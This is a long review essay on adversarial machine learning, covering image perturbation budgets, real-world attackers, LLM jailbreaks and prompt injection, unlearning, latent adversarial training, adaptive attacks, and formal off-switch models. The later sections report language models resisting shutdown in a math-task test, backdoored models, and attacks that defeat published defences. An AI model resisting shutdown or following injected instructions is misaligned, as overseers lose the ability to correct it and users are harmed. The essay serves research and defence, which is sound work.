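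In the most common example in the defence papers, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign and a self-driving car goes straight through the junction. The changes don't need to be tiny for this to happen, and those in the best-known demonstration were obvious. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so the car's designers have to deal with missing and misleading signs whether or not anyone attacks the classifier.

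In the malware story, the attacker wants to get a harmful program past a classifier. At least two papers defended such classifiers against changes to a few of the features that the classifier extracts from a program. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that a malware author would start from a randomly chosen malicious program, let alone stop at small edits. Sophisticated malware authors already encrypt the harmful part and randomize the code that decrypts it.

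The face recognition scenario is based on an experiment by Sharif and colleagues, who made spectacle frames that cause a system to mistake the wearer for someone else. An intruder using them to pass a guarded checkpoint would also have to fool the guard, and a good prosthetic disguise would fool both the guard and the system. If nobody is watching, he can wear whatever he likes. In a more plausible version, people on a blacklist try to get past cameras and guards who don't know their faces. They need to look like ordinary visitors, but they have no reason to stay close to any particular starting picture.

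Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they reduce accuracy on unmodified pictures. On Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures, an attacker would need about 16 random test images, on average, to find one that the most robust model gets wrong, and about 200 for the best ordinary model.

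Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper includes his dissent. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker could easily find and repeat them. In his view, a defence can justify some loss of accuracy if attackers are present often enough. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a sensible way to decide, but it depends on facts about attackers that researchers had not collected for the defence papers.

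### Two ways for the distance limit to fail

Even if an attacker did need his changes to be invisible, a norm would be a poor way to describe what he can do.

Take a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, covered in vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between black (0) and white (1). Slide the whole picture one pixel to the right and move the column that drops off the edge round to the left. The result is still a picture of thin vertical stripes, and it looks the same. But every black pixel has turned white and every white pixel has turned black:

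- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = 1
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(32 × 32 × 1²) = √1,024 = 32

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 (about 0.03) in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm, so the shifted picture is about 32 times over the first and 64 times over the second. No greyscale picture of this size could be farther from the original. A blank grey square, with every pixel at 0.5, is only half as far away. Sliding the stripes one more pixel brings the distance back to zero.

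Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image by one pixel is a large perturbation for most images under any of the standard norms. The shift barely alters a patch of clear sky, but it alters pixels along every edge. A defence that works perfectly within the usual perturbation limit therefore offers no assurance against such a shift.

They also tried a bigger change against the MNIST defence by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within the perturbation limit it was designed for. Their attacker could change only the background, meaning every pixel more than two steps from a bright part of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line at a random angle across the picture and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

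A less obvious failure is the opposite one, in which a model keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. If a change within the budget turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" counts as robust even though it is wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example. Its simplest case is a model that rounds every pixel to black or white, like the one Schott and colleagues tested. When the missing strokes of a 4 are added to a 1 in a grey just below the midpoint, a person can read the 4, but rounding erases the new strokes and the network receives the original 1.

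To find such pictures automatically, Jacobsen and colleagues used this procedure on MNIST:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8.
2. Go through the training digits of other classes, rotating, shifting, shearing and resizing each one slightly, and find the one that comes closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Make the 8 more like that 3. Under L0, which counts changed pixels, copy over only the groups of pixels that seem to matter. Under L-infinity, move each pixel towards the 3 by at most 0.3.

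Forty people then labelled the results, mixed in with untouched digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Out of 100 digits, the L0 attack succeeded on 55, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average, and the L-infinity attack succeeded on 21. (The running text of the 2019 paper also gives lower counts, 48 and 14.)

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested several defended networks on the altered digits that people now labelled differently. An undefended network matched the new human labels on 80% of the L0 examples, and the defended networks on between 27% and 58%. On the L-infinity examples with a budget of 0.3, the undefended network matched the new labels 33% of the time, and the network with the Mądry defence 0%.

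These samples are small; a third of 21 digits is only seven. The gap also depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The one in the 2019 paper scored only 54% on the L0 examples, slightly below two of the defended models, and 0% on the L-infinity ones. A second experiment is more convincing. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose. A network trained at 0.2 was already worse than an undefended one on invariance attacks of 0.3 and above.

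Their most striking result concerns a certified defence by Zhang and colleagues, proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically generated examples within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, about as expected from the proof, but people agreed with its answers only 63% of the time. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand, still within the limit, and the network agreed with people on 12% of them, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the altered picture no longer shows that digit.

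No choice of budget avoids both failures unless distance is measured so that every picture with the same label as the original is closer to it than any picture with a different label. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives a picture a new true label. If the budget is below ε*, the model may still fail on larger changes that don't affect the label, like the shifted stripes. If the budget is above ε*, the model has to keep the old label for some pictures whose true label has changed.

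Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. In their proof, a classifier stores one labelled example of each class and gives any new picture the label of the nearest example. With the right distance measure, that label is always correct. Researchers had adopted the distance limit as an easier substitute for asking people to label pictures, but a limit that never allowed a wrong label would require already having solved the recognition problem.

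It is less clear how much this affects ordinary photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and their budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual 8/255. For CIFAR-10, they cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers, and some researchers were already designing defences against changes of 32/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that attacks at only 8/255 invalidate the label on about one CIFAR-10 image in ten, which suggests that the problem also occurs at the standard budget once the model is robust enough.

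### A contest with human judges

Without a reliable measure of distance, people have to judge the images by looking at them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that relied on such judgments. The aim was a model that never makes a confident mistake, whether or not an attacker is involved. The paper's authors also included Goodfellow, Olsson and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI.

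The task was to tell birds from bicycles. A defender would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The model had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so that it couldn't abstain on everything. Attackers would get the code and the trained model, and could submit any image, without having to start from a given picture or stay close to it. A single image broke the defence if every human judge agreed that it obviously showed a bird and the model answered "bicycle", or the other way round. The first defence to last 90 days would win half the prize money, and the other half was for attackers.

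The option to abstain is clever because a model doesn't have to classify every strange picture an attacker can make, as long as it abstains on the ones it would get wrong. Birds and bicycles also make the labels unusually clear, which removes much of the difficulty that norms were meant to handle.

But the rules also show how inconvenient the broad definition is. Several people had to judge each attack image, so a team could submit no more than ten a day. Defenders could appeal against the judges' decisions, and a review board would decide which defences deserved prize money. A norm-bounded defence needs none of this, because a program can score it without human judges.

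Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that search for pixel changes and one that rotates and shifts the image. They expected many "uninteresting defenses" that would beat only those three attacks, and gave this as another reason to hold the full contest.

### Attacks and photographs the model has not met

An easier alternative, which Gilmer and colleagues had also recommended, is to keep some kinds of change out of training and use them only for testing. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, did this with 48 networks, each adversarially trained on photographs from a hundred classes of ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection than CIFAR-10. They used eight attacks, which were L-infinity, L2, and six that a defender might not have prepared for: changes measured by a third norm (L1), elastic warping,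 changes to the compressed JPEG version of a file, artificial fog, artificial snow, and a wavy pattern called Gabor noise. Each attack optimizes the details, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, to cause as much error as possible.

An attack can look weak or strong depending on how far the tester turns it up. Kang and colleagues therefore ran each one at six strengths, added up the network's accuracies, and divided by the sum of the best accuracies that training against that same attack had achieved. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as one trained for the attack in question. These are the results for L-infinity training:

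| Training budget (out of 255) | Accuracy, no attack | Score against L-infinity | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The first few rows support the small-perturbation programme, since training against one norm tripled the average score against attacks that weren't used in training. Beyond a budget of about 8, the L-infinity score keeps rising for a while, but the average against all other attacks falls. Someone who tested only against L-infinity would pick the network trained at 16 and miss that the one trained at 4 is both more accurate and more robust to other attacks.

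L2 training did somewhat better, averaging up to 50.7. Training against both norms together doubled the computation and raised the average to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations into the training pictures and uses no attacks, raised an ordinary network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 and made it slightly more accurate on clean pictures.

The unforeseen attacks are also formalizations, since real criminals don't use optimized snowflakes. The study shows that robustness to one artificial attack transfers partly to others and that too much training undoes some of the transfer, but it can't show how much that robustness would protect against a real fraudster.

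For people who study perturbations to prevent accidental failures, the relevant test is ordinary photographs from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One of their test sets was ImageNetV2, which three of them had helped build by repeating the original procedure for collecting ImageNet's test pictures. People do about equally well on both sets, but every model does worse on the new one.

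A more accurate model usually does better on both sets, so a high score on the new one doesn't show that a model is especially robust. Taori and colleagues corrected for this with a measure they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the old pictures, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new ones, and β is the accuracy on the new pictures expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. A model with ρ = 0 does exactly as well on the new pictures as expected. If a defence works in the wider world, ρ should be positive.

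Among the models with special training, robustness to norm-bounded attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it did not help predict how well a model would handle new photographs. The correlation for robustness to artificial noise, blur and weather was a little higher, at 0.24.

There were two exceptions. The first was a test on neighbouring video frames, which look almost identical to people but often get different answers from a model. This is the natural situation most like a small perturbation, so one would hope to see a benefit there. Adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points higher than expected on one video set and 4.9 points higher on the other. But the defence had also lowered their general accuracy, and they still scored 8.5 points below the same type of network without the defence on the first set and 0.7 points below it on the second.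 The other exception was ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points higher than expected on it and 5.7 points higher than its undefended counterpart.

Far more training data was the only thing that helped across several test sets, and even then the best model only cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Taori and colleagues, who included Carlini, said they did not want anyone to use their results to argue for abandoning research on adversarial examples, which they considered a security problem regardless of the results on ordinary photographs. Their position is fair, because the near-zero correlation counts against the hope that norm robustness makes vision more reliable in general, while the security claim depends on evidence about attackers.

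### What attackers do

Such evidence is scarce, partly because victims seldom publish it. At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, people from industry kept telling researchers that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) investigated this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems going wrong, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

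Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from a working phishing-website detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, and the company's experts had to decide. According to the slides presenting the work, the great majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked at a small sample of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

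This sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would miss the most successful attacks, which the detector would confidently classify as legitimate. Those could include pages that a phisher had altered by computing gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge more generally on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

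A spammer on Facebook faces four layers of detection, all of which combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including the repeated queries that many research attacks depend on. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The spammer gets no immediate verdict from the system and may not know that it uses a model. Under the standard rules, an attacker only has to fool one classifier, but a spammer who did that would still have to get past the rest of the system.

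The last case is a 2021 competition in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied on knowledge of phishing and used no adversarial machine learning. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so the attack that did best by the usual measure, the number of queries, took the longest to produce. Criminals care about time and money, but of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

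Many entries in collections of real-world attacks on AI are weaker than they sound. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews the cases in MITRE ATLAS, a well-known public catalogue, along with prominent papers that describe their attacks as practical. Some of these attacks would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In other cases, academics were testing a live system without malice, and it is unclear who else would bother to attack it.

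More recent work has not produced a clear counterexample. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation, but it adds some reasons to expect that intruders wouldn't use them. Intruders can't see inside a deployed model, outsiders can't query it freely, and its features depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust each one at will as he could with pixels. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are changes that require no knowledge of the model.

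*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers the best defense of using gradients in testing. An attacker who computes no gradients might still try random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and repeat. The study treats this as much the same attack with a slower way of choosing the next change. If so, researchers can reasonably use gradients to find weaknesses that a criminal might eventually find by trial and error. This argument doesn't justify the distance limit, though, because an attacker who is guessing has no reason to keep his changes small.

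## Did the move to language models correct the mistake?

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers in adversarial machine learning turned from image classifiers to large language models. Much of the new work concerns *jailbreaks* and *prompt injections*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document, hoping an AI agent working for someone else will read and follow them.

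Neither problem has a distance limit, so attackers may write whatever they like. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to allow this freedom in 2018, and on that point the field did correct its mistake. But "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model whether an attack has worked. Some critics of the old problem now worry that the new ones are too vague.

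### Why the distance limit disappeared

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain why jailbreak research has no equivalent of the distance limit used for images. That limit kept the original label valid. If an attacker swaps a photo of a cat for one of a dog, the classifier should change its answer, so the swap is not a successful attack. A chatbot, however, should withhold instructions for a bomb whatever the prompt looks like. The tester only has to check the reply, and limiting the prompt would not make that easier.

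Researchers now also study attackers who alter the model itself. Nobody allowed this in image research, because an attacker could simply train the classifier to be wrong. Researchers allow it with language models because someone who wants dangerous knowledge from a model doesn't care whether it stays good at other things.

If an attack can be any input that leads to harmful text, then asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed in counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues see no clear, universal standard for ruling out such cases.

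The timing suggests that the critics of 2018 did not bring about this change. Their arguments, and the bird-or-bicycle contest that followed, were available for years while, by Rando and colleagues' account, the vast majority of researchers stayed with the norm-bounded problem. Researchers moved when there were chatbots to attack. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) describe "a real explosion of interest" after ChatGPT's release, though in alignment generally and not in robustness. The distance limit was also easy to give up, because it did nothing for a jailbreak researcher.

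The criticism may still have had some influence. Researchers could have invented toy versions of the new problem, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but they mostly chose not to, perhaps because years of criticism had made them wary. New products seem to be the main cause of the change, but it's unclear from the timing how much the criticism contributed.

The move is also weaker evidence of crowding out than it looks. It shows that many researchers were free to work on something else. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers from 2023 to 2025 on attacks on language models and more than 200 on defences. But these researchers went to a new target, and malware and phishing, which image perturbations had supposedly stood for, did not obviously benefit when the image problem lost its appeal.

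### The fear of too little formalization

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress, because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Researchers can tell whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded by checking whether the label is wrong. For an attack on a chatbot, they have to judge whether the reply is harmful, and as Carlini told alignment researchers in 2024, they can't do that with a formula or a dictionary. People disagree about what is harmful, and non-experts can't tell whether a set of bomb instructions would work.

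Attacks are also harder to find. A pixel can change by 1/255, but words can't change by small amounts, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, people were still better than programs at finding the worst prompts. Defenders therefore can't easily generate strong attacks to train against. Evaluation is also harder because companies update their models without notice, so last month's result may describe a system that no longer exists.

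Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached similar conclusions independently. They object, among other things, that benchmarks combine unlike things in one score. For instance, a benchmark may count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Those models get worse robustness scores because of a design choice, even if no attack changes their behaviour.

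They also point out that an attack failing even with an unlimited budget is no longer a reliable sign of a flawed test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even when the model is undefended and the prompt is unrestricted. A tester who sees a low success rate therefore can't tell whether the defence is good or the attack is bad.

Their remedy is to work on smaller problems. One proposal is to test only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Another is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, so failing to find it would show a weakness in the search algorithm.

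These proposals would deliberately bring back convenient formalizations. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real attackers face input filters, output filters and account monitoring as well as a model, and that progress on a simplified task could create a false sense of security. They also concede that people working on the unsimplified problem discovered that merely rephrasing a request gets past most leading models.

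### Models as judges

The new field already has a convenient formalization in the judge model, which takes a request and a reply and labels the reply harmful or not. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence could run the same judge on its own output and block every reply the judge labels harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score by definition, however many harmful replies the judge misses.

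*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), on which Schwinn is the corresponding author, compared four judge models with human labellers, who rated 6,642 replies from four openly available models on a five-point scale. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. On some requests they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, so agreement among judges did not guarantee accuracy. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

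The title slightly overstates the finding. To save money, the researchers asked people to label only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are very common and easy to judge. The study is good evidence that many reported jailbreaks are false alarms, but it doesn't measure how often judges are right overall.

The human labels are a stand-in too. Labellers rated whether the model went along with the request, so useless instructions for a weapon counted as harmful if the model had tried to help. These ratings are a sensible way to test whether safety training holds, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone could do damage with the reply.

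Rando and colleagues report the reply that the problems look harder because "we are finally attempting to solve *real* security challenges". On this view, researchers always knew that small perturbations were a simplification, and they now study attackers who can do what real ones do. The reply seems right about the attackers but is less convincing about how attacks are scored, because a judge model flagging an output is about as far from someone coming to harm as a misclassified cat image is from a car crash. Rando and colleagues suggest that every paper declare whether it is about real-world security or scientific understanding, and that reviewers assess it accordingly.

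### How unlearning lost its test

Machine unlearning shows what happens when a problem gets more realistic and loses its definition along the way. It began as a way to remove the influence of particular data, for reasons such as privacy. Suppose someone asks a company to delete her record x from a dataset D after the company has trained a model on it. The aim was a procedure U that satisfies

U(A(D), x) ≈ A(D without x)

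where A is the training procedure and ≈ means that nobody can tell the two models apart. In other words, the model should end up as if it had never seen the record. For small classifiers, researchers have methods that achieve this exactly. They also have a test, called membership inference, which tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given example. If the test still detects x, the removal has failed.

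With language models, researchers began to use "unlearning" to mean removing a whole concept, such as Harry Potter or the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The old definition doesn't fit this aim, even for a developer who could afford to retrain. Rando and colleagues note that a model can learn much of Harry Potter's plot from Wikipedia, reviews and fan discussions without training on the books. A model retrained without the novels would therefore satisfy the old definition but still be able to identify Harry Potter.

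The developer could try to delete every text related to the subject from the training data, but the subject has no clear boundary. Knowledge about bioweapons overlaps with ordinary virology, which the developer wants the model to keep. Researchers therefore have no model that never learned the material to compare with, so they rely on test questions. If a model used to answer questions on dangerous biology correctly and now gets them wrong, they count the material as unlearned.

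A model can do badly on an exam and still know the material. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) worked with a small model that got 62.5% of such questions right, where guessing would get 25%. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%. Brief retraining on a tiny sample of the removed material brought the score back to 63.0%. A sample that small can't have taught the model the subject again, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

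This is nearly the reverse of the image case. The original definition of unlearning suited its purpose and came with a test, and it still works for someone who wants her record deleted. Researchers then moved to a purpose that arguably matters more for safety and kept the name, but the original guarantee doesn't cover the new purpose.

### Small perturbations return inside the model

Norm-bounded perturbations have also come back, now applied to the numbers inside a language model. The model turns each fragment of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these through many layers, each producing more numbers, called activations. Unlike text, these numbers can vary smoothly, so projected gradient descent works on them just as it works on pixels. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that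 researchers perturb these numbers because finding strong jailbreak prompts during training takes too much computation.

*Latent adversarial training*, the version Sheshadri and colleagues developed, perturbs the activations:

1. Take a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ.
2. Run the first part of the model, f, to get the activations f(x).
3. Find the change δ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, that makes the harmful answer most likely.
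4. Keep that change in place and train the model to give the refusal anyway.

If g is the rest of the model, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, this is

min over θ of Σ L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where δ minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Latent adversarial training has the same two-level structure as Mądry and colleagues' 2017 formula. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit on the size of the perturbation.

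A chatbot company's customers can't change the model's activations, so the method needs an argument that training against such changes also protects against real prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that models represent ideas more abstractly in their activations than in words, so training there might remove whatever produces the harmful behaviour instead of blocking one phrasing after another. They say their results support this hypothesis but don't yet confirm it. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys later theory on why training against changes to the embeddings should protect against real prompts, so part of the argument came after the method was already in use.

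The important difference from the image work is that they picked the budget, ε, by trying several values and seeing what worked, and measured success with text attacks outside that budget. Nobody has to believe that ε describes an attacker, because the scores wouldn't improve if the training didn't help against actual prompts.

Latent adversarial training did help. On Llama3-8B, a small open model, the most successful of six kinds of attack worked 48.8% of the time before any extra training, 14.3% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after latent adversarial training. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In tests on an older model, latent adversarial training took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while a method that searched for text attacks took more than 6,500 times as much. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that, in some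 cases, most of the successes their judge model reported were false positives, so the true attack success rates may be lower.

The method also worked on backdoors, which are hidden phrases that switch a model to harmful behaviour. Ordinary safety training had little effect on most of the five backdoored models, and it made one backdoor stronger. Adding latent perturbations greatly improved all five, even though the training didn't use the hidden phrases. The gain for unlearning was smaller. Brief retraining closed 59.9% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the method had been used, compared with 74.7% when it hadn't. All of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

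A later test exposed a familiar weakness. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama3-8B in five ways, including with natural-sounding prompts from another language model. They also trained two versions of their own, one on natural-sounding prompts alone and one on such prompts combined with perturbed embeddings.

| | No extra training | Latent adversarial training | Natural prompts only | Natural prompts and perturbations |
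|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful of four other attacks | 99% | 15% | 88% | 8% |
| Natural-sounding prompts | 98% | 94% | 23% | 32% |
| At least one of the five succeeds | 100% | 94% | 88% | 36% |
| Helpfulness score (XSTest) | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Latent adversarial training looks excellent in the first row of the table and nearly useless in the second. This resembles the MNIST defence that worked under one norm and failed under another. But the table also supports training with perturbations, since one of the other attacks succeeded 88% of the time against the model trained without them. The two kinds of training seem to protect against different attacks.

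Hu and colleagues' method had an advantage in this comparison because they trained it on prompts from the same kind of generator that supplied the natural-sounding attack. A judge model scored the results, so some of the successes may be false positives. The bottom row shows results on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Every defence in the table made the model less helpful on this test.

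Hu and colleagues also set ε to infinity and limited the perturbation only by the number of attack steps, so that they had one less setting to tune. The budget ε had defined the image problem for a decade, but it was now an optional part of training.

### Defences under adaptive attack

Moving to more realistic problems did not by itself make researchers test defences rigorously. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks tailored to each of twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks got past all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those rates were probably so low because many academic evaluations use attacks that don't adapt to the defence, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points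 out. Tramèr and colleagues had said much the same about image defences in 2020.

Schwinn and colleagues had predicted that outsiders would seldom re-examine language-model defences as they had image defences, because doing so takes too much computation. Outsiders did re-examine them, but Schwinn and colleagues were perhaps right that computation is the obstacle. The twelve-defence study had authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have access to far more computation than most academics.

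They also promised to revisit their arguments "one year or more" after publication and invited critics to take part. As of early December 2026 they do not appear to have published this retrospective, although they set no deadline. Some of the group's later work follows their advice. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which Schwinn co-wrote, is a shared toolbox for robustness research, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a set of requests on which judge models are more consistent.

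Companies increasingly surround their models with filters. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that one new filter, which reads each reply in the context of the whole conversation, reduced serious weaknesses from 19 to 9 per million test queries. That is a real improvement on a measure close to what a company cares about. The measured rate depends on how hard the testers tried, though, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that such testing regularly misses failures before a model's release. Rando and colleagues add that outsiders can't study layered, secret defences properly, so nobody can be sure how much of the gain comes from security rather than obscurity.

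The most encouraging recent result concerns prompt injection, where success is often easy to define, such as whether the agent sent the attacker's email. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to ignore instructions in untrusted text. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks, and gave the attacker 800 attempts at each task. The strongest available attack, from the twelve-defence study, hijacked 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier defence of this type. Meta-SecAlign's designers had reported single-digit rates against attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. The SecPO model did about as well on ordinary tasks as it had before the training.

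Chen and colleagues began with a formal requirement. Let π be the model's distribution over possible outputs, x_clean a task with its documents, and x_inj the same task after an attacker has added instructions. A perfectly secure model would satisfy

π(· | x_inj) = π(· | x_clean)

so the injection would make no difference at all. During training the defender writes the injection himself, which means he still has the clean version. He can give that version to the original, undefended model and use its answers as the standard for the attacked one.

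In prompt injection, the model should always carry on as if the attacker's text weren't there, whatever that text says. This requirement is precise and makes examples easy to label. Small image perturbations offered the same convenience, but only with a limit on their size.

The defence assumes that someone has told the agent which text to trust. Chen and colleagues exclude cases where the agent must work that out for itself, and cases where it should follow an instruction it finds in a document, such as when its owner asks it to do what a colleague's email requests. Their main tests also assume that the attacker can't see the model's weights. Even within those limits, an attacker with 800 attempts succeeds on about one task in eleven, and the evidence so far comes from the people who built the defence.

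## What did the formal model of the off switch prove, and what did it assume?

Researchers studied small image perturbations for about five years before Gilmer and colleagues asked at length whether real attackers followed the rules this work assumed. Research on whether a machine would let people switch it off also replaced a vague worry with a small problem that researchers could solve exactly, but critics found the main limits within about a year.

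In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a capable machine might have a reason to stop them, even if nobody had given it a goal of surviving. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch improves its chances. The same argument applies to many other goals, and later theorems about power-seeking tried to make it precise.

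In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the step from this argument to a catastrophe needs more support than it usually gets. A machine may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying switched on could serve one of them while harming another. He also reviews a test of thirteen language models by Schlatter and colleagues. While the models worked through maths problems, they saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. At least some of the resistance therefore seems to come from unclear instructions.

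### A goal that only the human knows

The formal model of shutdown belongs to a family called *assistance games*. A human and a robot act in the same world and earn the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Both try to maximize

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, γ makes later rewards count for less, and θ describes what the human wants. The robot can't see θ and has to infer it from what she does.

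Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced this version in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out a person's goal from her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell explained the difference in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. If a robot watched someone's morning routine and simply adopted her goal, it would try to drink coffee itself. A robot in an assistance game would instead learn to have her coffee ready.

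*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the off-switch problem to a single decision. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human always judges correctly.

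| Robot's choice | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

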